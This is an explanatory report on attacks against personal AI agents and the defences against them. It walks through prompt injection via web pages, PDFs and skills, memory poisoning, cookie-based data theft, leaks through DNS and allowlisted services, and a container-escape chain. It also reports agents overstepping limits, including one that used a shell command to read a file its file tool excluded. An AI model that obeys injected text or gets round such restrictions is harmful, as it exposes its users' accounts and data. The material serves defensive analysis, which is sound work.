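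OpenClaw applies the untrusted label only when a tool declares that its results come from the network, so reading a local file doesn't trigger it. Mail fetched by a command-line skill, the kind of delivery Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used, would also need that declaration to be labelled. OpenClaw's *Provenance* acknowledges that the exclusions don't prevent a tool with the right access from writing to the files directly, and it doesn't claim immunity to poisoning. OpenClaw can also exclude the whole of MEMORY.md from automatic loading once it has recorded the file as untrusted, so a single bad write may keep the good entries from loading too.

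Another remedy is to let users read and correct the memory. New America recommends dashboards where people can view, edit or delete what an agent has stored, limits on how long it keeps health and financial details, and modes without memory for settings such as medicine and law. Users can already read OpenClaw's files, and DREAMS.md logs each consolidation. But few people will read through months of notes, and the email attacks depended on users not doing so.

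Asking the agent what it has just done takes less effort. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken, the attack's complete success rate against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. The question mostly exposed the injection rather than preventing it. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The user then had to remove it, but nobody is there to read the agent's report during a scheduled run.

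A false memory can be hard to remove because consolidation may have merged it with true ones. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted in August, addresses this by recording which sessions each consolidated entry came from. A "forget" command can then delete every tracked entry derived from a given session or person, even if the entry also drew on clean sessions. It also prevents the dreaming process from recreating those entries from that session. If the agent edited a memory file directly, the command reports the file but leaves it unchanged, because OpenClaw can't tell which lines are affected.

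Memories that pass these defences can still be checked when the agent is about to rely on them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) distinguishes such act-time defences from those applied when the agent stores or retrieves a memory. One example is the checklist skill that did best in Wang and colleagues' tests, which had the agent ask for confirmation if an action rested only on a stored note or an inferred habit, whatever the age of the note.

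How well a second check works depends on what the memory contains. If a false entry describes a habit of issuing refunds, an agent can check Stripe's records and find that no such refunds took place. If a false entry gives the user's preferred backup address, the agent has no outside record to check it against, so only the user can tell that it is wrong.

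## Browser operation

A browser lets an agent use almost any online service, including the many without an API. The agent can renew a parking permit or compare hotels on the same pages its user would see. Some agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, work inside the user's own browser, while others, including Muse, use a browser in the cloud. In both cases, strangers write most of what the agent reads, and the browser often holds logins to the user's accounts.

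### What the agent receives

The runtime has to turn a page into something the model can process. It usually supplies one or more of these:

- Page text comes from the document object model, the browser's internal record of every element on the page, including some that it doesn't display.
- The accessibility tree is a structured outline that the browser makes for screen readers. It lists headings, links, buttons and form fields with their labels.
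- A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it.

With the first two, the runtime numbers the elements and the model outputs the number of the one to click, such as 1582. With a screenshot, the model outputs the coordinates to click. The runtime then performs the click in the browser.

Iqbal (2026) argues in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that all three views omit information the browser has. The browser records where each document came from and what each element can do, for example that a link can open another page but a paragraph can't. Once the runtime has converted the page, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text.

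Iqbal cites measurements showing that 92% of web pages include third parties, such as advertisers and payment services, and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. Those third parties load others, so about half of websites display content from companies they didn't load themselves. An agent that visits a reputable shop may therefore read text from dozens of businesses that neither the user nor the shop chose, and some of that text may be invisible to the user.

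An agent also weakens browser protections that depend on a person watching. Browsers wait for a click before allowing certain pop-ups, ask the user before letting a site use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. These protections do little if the agent does the clicking and nobody looks at the address. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a convincing fake Walmart shop, with no hidden instructions on the page. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

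### Inherited sign-ins

When someone signs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from the signed-in user, so people don't have to type a password on every page. An agent working in its user's everyday browser therefore starts out signed in to the bank, the doctor's portal and every other site the user hasn't logged out of.

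The security company Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, reports that these browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies for requests the agent makes. A login code sent to the user's phone gives little protection, because the user has already entered it.

A cloud browser also collects cookies, and after a few months of use it may hold mostly the same logins as the user's own browser.

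### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy prevents code from one origin from reading or acting on another origin's content. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so the policy protects a bank's page from a dubious website open in a neighbouring tab. Browsers reinforce the policy by running different sites in separate processes.

The policy restricts code that runs inside web pages, and an agent works from outside them. It reads the first tab into its context and then acts in the second tab as the user. The two tabs never communicate directly, but information can pass between them through the model:

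hostile page → context → signed-in account → context → attacker's site

To the browser, this looks like a user visiting several sites in a row. Iqbal quotes the browser maker Brave, which calls the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions from a page.

Websites also lose a defence of their own. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a page, for example through a comment form, and the code runs with the site's authority. Sites prevent this by removing code from anything their users submit. A comment that contains instructions for an agent has no code to remove, so it gets through.

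### A summary that opens an account

In one Trail of Bits demonstration of the whole sequence, the hostile page was a text file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

1. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
2. The runtime fetches the page and adds its text to the context. The text claims that everything in the session is trusted, lists a series of steps and then redefines "summarise" as carrying them out.
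3. The model follows those steps and requests a page from another service, one where the user is signed in. The browser attaches the cookie, so the service returns the user's private page.
4. The model finds the user's name in the page's greeting and builds a web address that contains it.
5. The runtime opens that address, and the request itself carries the name out of the browser.

The user had asked the agent only for a summary. The researchers took just a name, but a page that can direct an agent to a greeting can probably also direct it to a bank balance.

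Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site along with the user's cookies. The comparison may understate the problem, because an agent reads the other site's reply as part of its normal work and can pass it on. In cross-site request forgery, the hostile page could trigger an action, such as a change of email address, but the same-origin policy usually prevented it from reading the reply.

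### Trust zones and demonstrated attacks

Trail of Bits explains such attacks by dividing an agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's local state. Third-party servers usually run the model, so anything in the chat context may leave the user's computer. Each website the user visits is a browsing origin with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers.

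An attack moves data between these zones in ways the user didn't intend. Trail of Bits identifies four such movements:

- Injection brings untrusted content into the chat context.
- Context in brings private data from a browsing origin into the chat context.
- Reverse context in uses data from the chat context to change something at a browsing origin, for instance by logging the user in.
- Context out sends data from the chat context to the external network.

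Every attack the researchers demonstrated began with an injection, and most combined it with at least one other movement.

| Attack | What happened | Movements after the injection |
|---|---|---|
| False information | The agent stated that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon | None |
| Login swap | The agent signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled | Reverse context in |
| Chat leak | The agent put details from the conversation into a web address and opened it | Context out |
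| Cross-site leak | The agent took a name from a signed-in service | Context in, context out |
| Location leak | The agent searched for nearby restaurants and inferred the user's city | Context in, context out |
| Message leak | A direct message on Instagram led the agent to reveal contacts or parts of messages | Context out |
| History pollution | The agent added unwanted sites to the browsing history | Reverse context in |

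The login swap is less obvious than the others because the attacker gives the user access to an account instead of taking access. A user who believes the account is their own may type private information into it. The location leak doesn't require a private account, since search results already depend on the user's location.

The Instagram attack can work on any site that displays text written by other people. Trail of Bits lists Reddit, LinkedIn, Slack and Wikipedia among the examples. Because the attack doesn't require a visit to a hostile site, advice to avoid suspicious websites is of limited use to someone whose agent reads their messages.

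Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to take part in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree when to publish a flaw. The demonstrations show that the attacks worked on real products, but not how often they would succeed. The researchers say the models' training was "not a real obstacle in practice". Newer models resist injections much better, but how cookies and data move around them depends on the browser's design.

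### The flaws in Muse's browser

Many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could combine a prompt injection with a known browser flaw to take over the browser. In November 2026, the security company NebuSec showed that an attack on an agent could start from a browser flaw, without prompt injection.

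NebuSec published its work on Muse on 20 November. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes three weaknesses that NebuSec's researchers used in turn. The first was in the Chromium browser that Muse uses for jobs such as turning web pages into PDFs. When Muse exported a specially made page, the page could run code inside the agent's container, a sealed-off part of the user's virtual machine.

The second flaw was in Sentinel, the layer that checks everything the agent sends out. It misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the researchers could send the user's conversations and memories to an outside server without triggering an approval. They could also alter both, which would let an attacker plant a false memory without having to get a model to save it.

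The third was a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the rest of the virtual machine. The researchers exploited it to escape from the container and gain full control of the virtual machine. That gave them access to the stored credentials for the user's connected accounts, the saved files and Sentinel. They didn't reach the underlying server or any other user's machine, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

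Muse's team had said at launch that its design anticipated attacks on the agent and aimed to "limit the potential damage". The damage stayed within one user's machine, but that machine held nearly everything of value to the user. NebuSec maintains that each control worked as designed. That is hard to reconcile with Sentinel misclassifying requests, unless the design itself was at fault.

NebuSec says it demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, not on real users, and that Muse's team fixed all the weaknesses before publication. When The Hacker News published its report on 21 November, Meta had neither confirmed the fixes publicly nor commented on the research. It is unclear from NebuSec's account whether anyone had used the flaws to take user data before the fixes.

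The model's judgement played almost no part in this attack, as with a script inside a malicious skill. The attacker only needed Muse to open and export a page, which is an ordinary request, and the page's code carried out the rest of the attack.

Attackers can also target an agent through a browser extension, without relying on a page's text. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* reported that a single extension could take over the AI features of five Chromium-based products: Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude. Some of the demonstrations reached files, sensors and browser data. The attacker first has to get the extension installed, which is harder than publishing a web page.

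### How often injections succeed

The best recent result for a browser agent comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that isn't limited to browsers, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

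How reassuring it is to see zero successful attacks depends on the attacker. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker, a program that tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. It compared models on their own with models behind older and newer sets of safeguards. Zero successes against such an attacker would be a strong result. A fixed list of attacks is a weaker test because it reveals little about how the agent would handle an attacker who can see what failed and try something else.

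The number of scenarios matters too. If the 129 were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of p would produce no successes with probability (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

so the result would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 43. Real attackers don't pick at random, either. They look for whatever the test left out.

Older results show how much repeated attempts can help attackers. The table gives attack success rates from Gray Swan's 2025 test of Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from Anthropic's February 2026 test of Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat. In the second test, the agent had extended reasoning turned on and operated a computer through its graphical interface, not just a browser.

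| Model and test | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, general injection test | On | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, general injection test | On | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, general injection test | On | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

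At least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, more than thirteen times the 4.7% rate for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be 99.2% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so some situations are evidently easy to exploit while others resist repeated attacks. In Anthropic's February tests, the same model without any safeguards resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a low rate for one kind of work is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

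In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. That implies an attack success rate below Opus 5's 2.0%, provided the benchmark hasn't changed. A successor, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November.

These figures are for Anthropic's models, and the Opus 5 browser result applies to Anthropic's own software. Muse and dots use other companies' models and different runtimes, so their rates could be quite different. In a test published in October 2026, Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and gave them to a conventional planner, a model that reads the whole page and decides what to do. The attacks got past the planner 73.1% of the time. That is much worse than Anthropic's figures, but it counts harmful steps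 in the plan before any further check could block them, so it isn't directly comparable with a developer's figure for a finished product.

OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Opus 5's results are consistent with that, but they suggest that ordinary attackers may soon find it easier to exploit software flaws or set up convincing fake shops than to use hidden text.

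### Injections on the public web

Iqbal cites two reports of live websites containing instructions aimed at AI agents. In demonstrations by researchers, hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to reveal one-time login codes and credit card numbers, and specially made links caused agents to send out email and calendar data.

There is less evidence of actual harm than these examples suggest. Text on a public page shows that someone hoped an agent would read it, but no agent may have obeyed. The leaked codes and card numbers show that commercial products were vulnerable, but not that criminals have profited. A successful theft might also go unnoticed, since the agent would have used the victim's own browser and a valid login.

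### Signed-out and separate browsing

The simplest defence is to give the agent a browser that isn't signed in to anything. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, with no access to the user's cookies, history or local storage. In the summary example, the service would then have returned a login page instead of the user's name. A separate browser also prevents the login swap and history pollution from affecting the user's own browser.

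Signed-out browsing protects the user's accounts, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, and the agent can still leak whatever is already in its context. For a personal agent that could be a lot, because the runtime may load months of memories about the user at the start of a session.

An agent without logins is less convenient, since it can look up train times but can't change a booking. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to sign in again inside the separate browser when a task needs it. This limits the exposure to one account at a time, provided the agent doesn't keep the session open afterwards. A separate profile with only a few low-risk accounts is a similar compromise. Trail of Bits doesn't give success rates for any of these arrangements, but a malicious page can't get an agent to use a login cookie that the browser doesn't have.

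### Restrictions on sites and addresses

Another approach is to limit where the agent can go. Claude's web-fetching tool opens only exact addresses that the user has typed or that its companion search tool has returned. As Willison explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, this blocks the obvious attack, in which the model adds private data to the end of an attacker's address and opens it. The runtime enforces the rule, so persuading the model to break it doesn't work. But the researcher Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design.

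Lists of approved sites have similar gaps. Trail of Bits got around one by having the agent look up a nonexistent address within an approved domain, with the stolen data in its name. The page never loaded, but the DNS lookup exposed the data to anyone watching unencrypted lookups. The researchers also leaked data through Google by combining it with rare search terms. Website owners can monitor which searches lead to their sites, so an attacker could use those terms to spot the searches containing the data.

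A stricter proposal from Trail of Bits extends the same-origin policy to the agent. The runtime keeps a set O of the origins of every page and attachment that tools have loaded into the conversation, and treats each file as an origin of its own. The number of origins in O determines which requests the agent can make:

- If O is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If O contains one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
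- If O contains two or more, it can't send any.

In the summary example, loading the hostile page adds its origin to O. The later request to the signed-in service goes to a different origin, so the runtime refuses it without having to decide whether the page was malicious. Web search returns text from many sources, so the agent could search the web only while O is empty.

The rule would also stop much ordinary work. An agent that had opened one hotel's website couldn't open a second to compare prices. Memory causes another problem that the proposal doesn't address. If the agent saves a note from a hostile page today and starts a new conversation tomorrow, O is empty again, but the attacker's text is back in the context. The runtime would have to store each note's origin with it, as OpenClaw's newer memory labels partly do.

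### Using the structure of the page

Iqbal's system, INTACT, is less restrictive. It lets the agent read and use pages with many authors, but limits each element to what that element could do in an ordinary browser. It works in three stages.

INTACT first records who created or changed each element of a page, by monitoring scripts as the page loads and marking whatever third parties create or modify. Browsers don't track this reliably, because they treat everything a third party's script writes into a page as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the wrong party. Google's agent in Chrome hides frames from origins unrelated to the task, but it can miss content that third-party scripts write into the page, for the same reason.

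Next, it gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of the steps planned so far. The model gets no other element's text, so an instruction in an advertisement to press the "transfer" button can't affect the decision about that button.

Finally, the runtime checks each step against what the element can do. A heading outside any link or button can't respond to a click, so the runtime rejects a request to click it, regardless of its text. The runtime also prompts the user for consent before the agent acts on third-party content.

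On the same 1,091 pages, 73.1% of attacks got past the conventional planner, compared with 12.8% for INTACT's planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It also slows the agent, because the model must consider elements separately, though Iqbal estimates that handling them in parallel could remove most of the delay.

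Other defences rely on the website's owner or a language model to label the untrusted parts of a page. One of these, Untrusted Content Masking, allowed no attacks when its labels were right, but a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate to 6%, compared with 8% for a defence that relied on warnings in the prompt. INTACT gets its labels from the browser's activity, which makes mislabelling less likely, though it assumes that a page's scripts don't tamper with the monitoring.

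INTACT leaves important gaps for a personal agent. It trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, so a stranger's comment on a forum would probably count as the forum's content. The model would still process the comment separately from the rest of the page, but the runtime might not ask for consent before using a link in it. Iqbal also excludes multi-page attacks and hostile sites. The fake Walmart shop falls into the second group because its checkout button was real and belonged to the site the agent was visiting.

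## File access and running programs

A signed-out browser protects the user's accounts only if the agent can't get the logins another way. Browsers store their cookies, usually encrypted, on the same disk as personal files such as tax returns and family photos. Access to that disk lets an agent do work that no website offers, such as sorting scanned letters or turning a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet. How much an attacker could gain from this access depends mainly on how much of the disk the agent can open and whether it can run programs.

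### Four levels of access

The highest level of access is a shell, a program that takes written commands and runs other programs in response.

| Level | What the agent can read | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| One uploaded file | That file | Nothing on the user's disk; it returns an edited copy |
| One folder | Every document in the folder, including forgotten ones | Any file in the folder, by editing, overwriting or deleting it |
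| The home directory | Documents, photos, browser profiles, keys and many saved passwords | All of these, plus settings that other programs load when they start |
| A shell | Nearly anything the user's account can read | Nearly anything the account can change, including installed programs and scheduled jobs |

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent for office work, in January 2026. Anthropic says the agent reads and writes files only in folders the user has connected, and runs shell commands in a separate virtual machine. Limiting access by folder is easy to understand, but people rarely remember everything they have put in a folder.

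Access to the home directory is much riskier, because it contains credentials as well as documents. Programs look for credentials in standard places, so an attacker knows where to find them. Amazon's command-line tools, for instance, read the keys to a customer's cloud account from a text file in a folder called .aws. Forkast, summarising an account by Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent read this file and sent its contents to an outside server in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction was in the user's own prompt, so there was no text from an outside source for the model to flag as suspicious. An attacker could get the same result by persuading a user to paste in a malicious prompt.

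A shell can give an agent more access than its file tool does, because operating systems mostly grant permissions to accounts. Any program the agent starts from the shell has the permissions of the account it runs under, whatever limits the developer built into the file tool. In 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this with Google's programming tool Antigravity. Its file tools would not open a file of secret keys because the project's settings excluded it. According to Willison, the model then identified a shell command that could print the same file.

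An agent with shell access can also change the programs the user relies on. Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) reports that any script running as the current user could replace the main program file of another Mac app without triggering a security warning. The app had to come from the web rather than Apple's store, and the user had to have opened it at least once. Mysk demonstrated the problem with the messaging app Signal, which was not at fault. After the swap, a user who opened Signal would unknowingly run the attacker's version.

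Running the shell in a virtual machine, as Cowork does, avoids most of this. Commands then affect the virtual machine and whatever the user has shared with it, not the whole account.

### Documents that carry instructions

Even the lowest level of access, reading files, exposes an agent to attack, because an outsider may have written the file. In September 2025, a researcher hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background and gave the file to the agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. The instructions were to collect client names and revenue figures from the team's other pages, build a web address out of them and pass it to the search tool. The user had only asked for a summary of one file, but the agent could also read the rest of the workspace.

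In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct version on OpenClaw and three similar agents. They wrote a command into a file and asked each agent to read the file. With an open model from the Qwen family, three of the four agents ran the command without asking. The attack failed when the researchers switched OpenClaw to Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5.5.

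Newer models do better still. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. None succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which automatically checks actions before the agent takes them. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests an attack that he doubts any such check could stop. In this attack, a software package's setup instructions look ordinary, but one of them is to run a helper program whose code steals data.

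### Skills as installed software

Skills can create this problem routinely. The core of a skill is a written description that the model interprets, so the same skill can lead to different tool requests on different days. A skill can also include scripts, ordinary programs that the model may run without reading their code. Scripts were the more effective form of attack in Wang and colleagues' tests.

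PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a realistic attack on Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for its office programs. Users can add skills that they find online, and PromptArmor's test skill compared two documents for inconsistencies. Its script produced a full report but also opened a connection to the researchers' server. It did this by misusing a service that copied files in and out of the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent runs code. The researchers could then send commands and read the user's email, files and chat history. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it.

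Security specialists call this a supply-chain risk, because the attack arrives inside something the user chose to install. Pirch and colleagues put the number of skills on marketplaces at more than a million in May 2026, and cite a February report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that documented hundreds of malicious ones.

Reading a skill before installing it can fail to reveal an attack. In another of Pirch and colleagues' tests, a skill downloaded more code after installation and ran it immediately, so there was nothing incriminating to find beforehand. This worked on OpenClaw and two of the other agents. Automatic scanning can also fail. OpenClaw's security audit checked for a particular risky command but detected only one way of writing it.

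Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills should declare what access they need, just as a phone app has to ask for access to the camera or contacts. A weather skill, for example, does not need to read email. Few current agents enforce such specific permissions, so a skill can often use whatever the agent can.

### Two leaks through permitted destinations

To steal a file, an attacker needs a way to send it out as well as a way in, so developers restrict where an agent can send data. Anthropic says that most of its engineering effort on agent safety has gone into boundaries like these, and that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred at them.

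One of these failures affected Cowork within days of its release. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill. The file contains instructions for the agent to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's own file-storage service, using the attacker's access key. The instructions are in white one-point type with the lines squeezed together, so a reader wouldn't see them.

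Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address, but the upload used Anthropic's, which was allowed. The document, a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, went into the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork never asked for approval.

PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records through the same route in a separate test. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but launched Cowork without fixing it.

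The May leak did not require the agent to connect directly to an outside server. The attack described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* begins with a skill of 81 lines, five of them malicious. When the user asks for a review of the week's work, the agent retrieves download links for recent files. Anyone who has these links can use them. The agent then sends the user a Teams message containing images whose web addresses include the links. When the user opens the message, Teams tries to load the images from the attacker's server, and its requests contain the links.

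Copilot Cowork normally asked before sending a message, except to the user's own account, and users couldn't change that exception. The exception seems reasonable, since writing to oneself discloses nothing. The attack worked in all five trials. More documents leaked with Opus 4.7 than with automatic model selection, because Opus searched more thoroughly.

In both cases, the check worked as designed. It verified the address but not whose account would receive the file or what would happen when someone opened the message. Uploads to the user's account and to the attacker's both go to Anthropic. Chen, Denis and colleagues encountered the same limit with memory files.

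Other lists of permitted sites have had similar weaknesses. Antigravity's default list included a service that lets anyone create an address and record every request made to it. In 2025, researchers found that Salesforce, a customer-management software company, still trusted an expired web domain. They bought the domain and received data sent to it. Permission to contact a site therefore covers everything an agent can do there, including through other people's accounts, and may remain in place after the reason for granting it is gone.

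According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's fix sends requests through a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that accepts only the credential issued for that session. Legitimate requests can still reach the destination, but an attacker's key no longer works.

PromptArmor offered administrators a workaround for the Copilot leak, not a fix from Microsoft. They can block downloads of sensitive files, which prevents the agent from obtaining the links. But people can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word. PromptArmor attributed the problem to connecting the agent to so many systems, each of which behaved acceptably by itself. The flaw that Microsoft mitigated in August was separate.

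### The Muse Mac app

Connecting many systems to one agent also makes the agent's own software a target. On 17 September 2026, Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can, with permission, use local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a way for malware already on the computer to take over Muse.

The weakness was an undocumented setting that determined where the Muse app sent dictated speech. Any program running as the logged-in user could change it, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). Once an attacker's program had done so, the app sent the audio and text of the user's next dictated request to that program instead of Meta. The attacker could read the request and add instructions that Muse would trust. The app also sent a token proving that the user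 had signed in, which let the attacker read the account's chat history and control the agent directly.

The token worked for every device on the account. Without putting any malware on his own iPhone, Wardle used the token to make Muse on that phone report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send.

A hijacked agent can give an attacker access that ordinary malware lacks. Malware that runs as the user can already read much of the home directory, but macOS protections for individual apps normally prevent one program from using another's files, saved logins, microphone or camera. To collect messages, calendar entries and a phone's location, an attacker would usually have to get past several of these protections and break into the phone as well. Muse's user had already given one app access to all of this information. Wardle also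 warned that security software might miss the attack because the commands come from a legitimate, signed app.

Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta classed the flaw as a local privilege escalation, meaning that a program already on the machine could gain more power than it should have. His description is accurate but omits that the extra power extended to a phone. Wardle confirmed the patch but pointed out that an attacker could get the necessary local access by tricking someone into pasting a single command.

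The attack was a demonstration and could not break into a Mac by itself. It did not get past the macOS protection for saved passwords or the separation between users in Meta's cloud. In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them. The patch blocked this attack, but users who grant the app the same permissions still give one app all of that access.

### Isolation between users, skills and files

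Operating systems have for decades dealt with programs that can't be trusted, and Pirch and colleagues ask how far the same methods would protect an agent. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, skills to programs, tools to the requests that programs make to the system, and the runtime to the kernel, which decides whether to grant those requests. An agent's runtime should therefore protect the machine even when the model has been fooled, just as a kernel has to when a user has been fooled.

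The researchers tested four open-source agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. Each agent had its own virtual machine. They tried 16 attacks, either through a malicious skill or by messaging the agent as someone it was allowed to talk to. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what happened, so they did not have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

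The table gives the results most relevant to isolation. A dash means that the attack did not apply.

| What the attack achieved | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user obtained another user's secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One user altered another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One skill read another skill's private file | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| A skill's script overwrote the agent's memory | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
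| A user had the agent rewrite its own program code | Yes | No | No | No |
| A user obtained a secret from the home folder | Yes | No | No | No |
| A user had the agent switch off its own security settings | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against Nanobot and IronClaw. IronClaw's count is low partly because it lacks some features, so four of the attacks did not apply to it.

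NemoClaw's container protected the home folder and the agent's program code, but did not separate the users and skills inside it. A single container around an agent can protect the computer from the agent, but it doesn't keep one skill's data from another skill, or what one person told the agent from the next person who asks. The first row matters even for an agent with one owner, because "another user" can be a relative or colleague whom the owner has allowed to message it.

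Pirch and colleagues trace these failures to two design choices. The results of every tool go into the same context, whereas an operating system gives each program its own memory. And the code that enforces file permissions runs with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of one may be able to change the other. They suggest running each skill in a fresh context that contains only the data it needs.

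The researchers also conclude that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks, but their results only partly support this. With GPT-5.5 in place of the Qwen model, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, although the researchers had not adapted their prompts to the new model. On IronClaw, six of the seven still worked. The better model helped most on OpenClaw, whose runtime enforced the least, but only by declining requests that the runtime would have carried out.

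The tests used versions from around April 2026 with mostly default settings, which a knowledgeable owner could tighten.

### Files lost without an attacker

Isolation limits where an agent can do damage, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the folder the agent is supposed to work in. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of one folder into a new one. According to Gupta's published account, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files to the nonexistent folder. Gupta inferred that Windows gave each file the missing folder's name, so each one overwrote the last. When the agent later looked for the files, it couldn't find them.

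Gupta had asked for the files to be moved, so a request to approve the command would probably have looked fine. Checking that the new folder existed would have prevented the loss.

The recycle bin is little help in such cases because shell commands usually bypass it. A file-synchronising service may copy the deletion to all of a user's devices, though many such services keep deleted files for a few weeks. A snapshot, a saved copy of the disk's state at one moment, is more dependable. Pirch and colleagues returned each virtual machine to a clean snapshot before every attack, which undid any changes from the previous one. A user could recover deleted or overwritten files in the same way but would lose any work done since the snapshot, which would be at most an hour's work if snapshots were taken hourly.

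The copies must be stored where the agent can't delete them, as Chen, Denis and colleagues found when they restored an agent's memory. Even then, a snapshot reverses only changes to the disk. It would have restored Gupta's files, but it could not have retrieved the loan estimate from the attacker's account.

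## Calendars and scheduled work

An agent with calendar access can see where its user will be and, with write permission, change those arrangements. A snapshot can restore an overwritten file, but it can't undo a cancelled meeting, because the guests may already have made other plans. Many agents also start work on a schedule, without anyone asking.

### What a calendar reveals

A calendar entry usually has a title, a time, a place and a list of guests. Suppose someone's calendar shows choir practice every Tuesday evening, a clinic appointment every second Thursday, and flights on the 12th and 19th of next month. Anyone who reads it knows where this person will be on Tuesday evening and when their home may be empty, and can guess that they are having treatment. A calendar can reveal this weeks ahead, unlike a phone's current location. Regular entries also remain useful to an intruder who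 later loses access.

Meeting titles alone can reveal a lot. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) got Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to put the titles of six meetings into a web address and open it, which sent the titles to an outside server. They rated the privacy impact of leaked meetings as severe, one step below that of leaked emails, and the impact of revealing the user's town or neighbourhood as only moderate.

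### Other people's time

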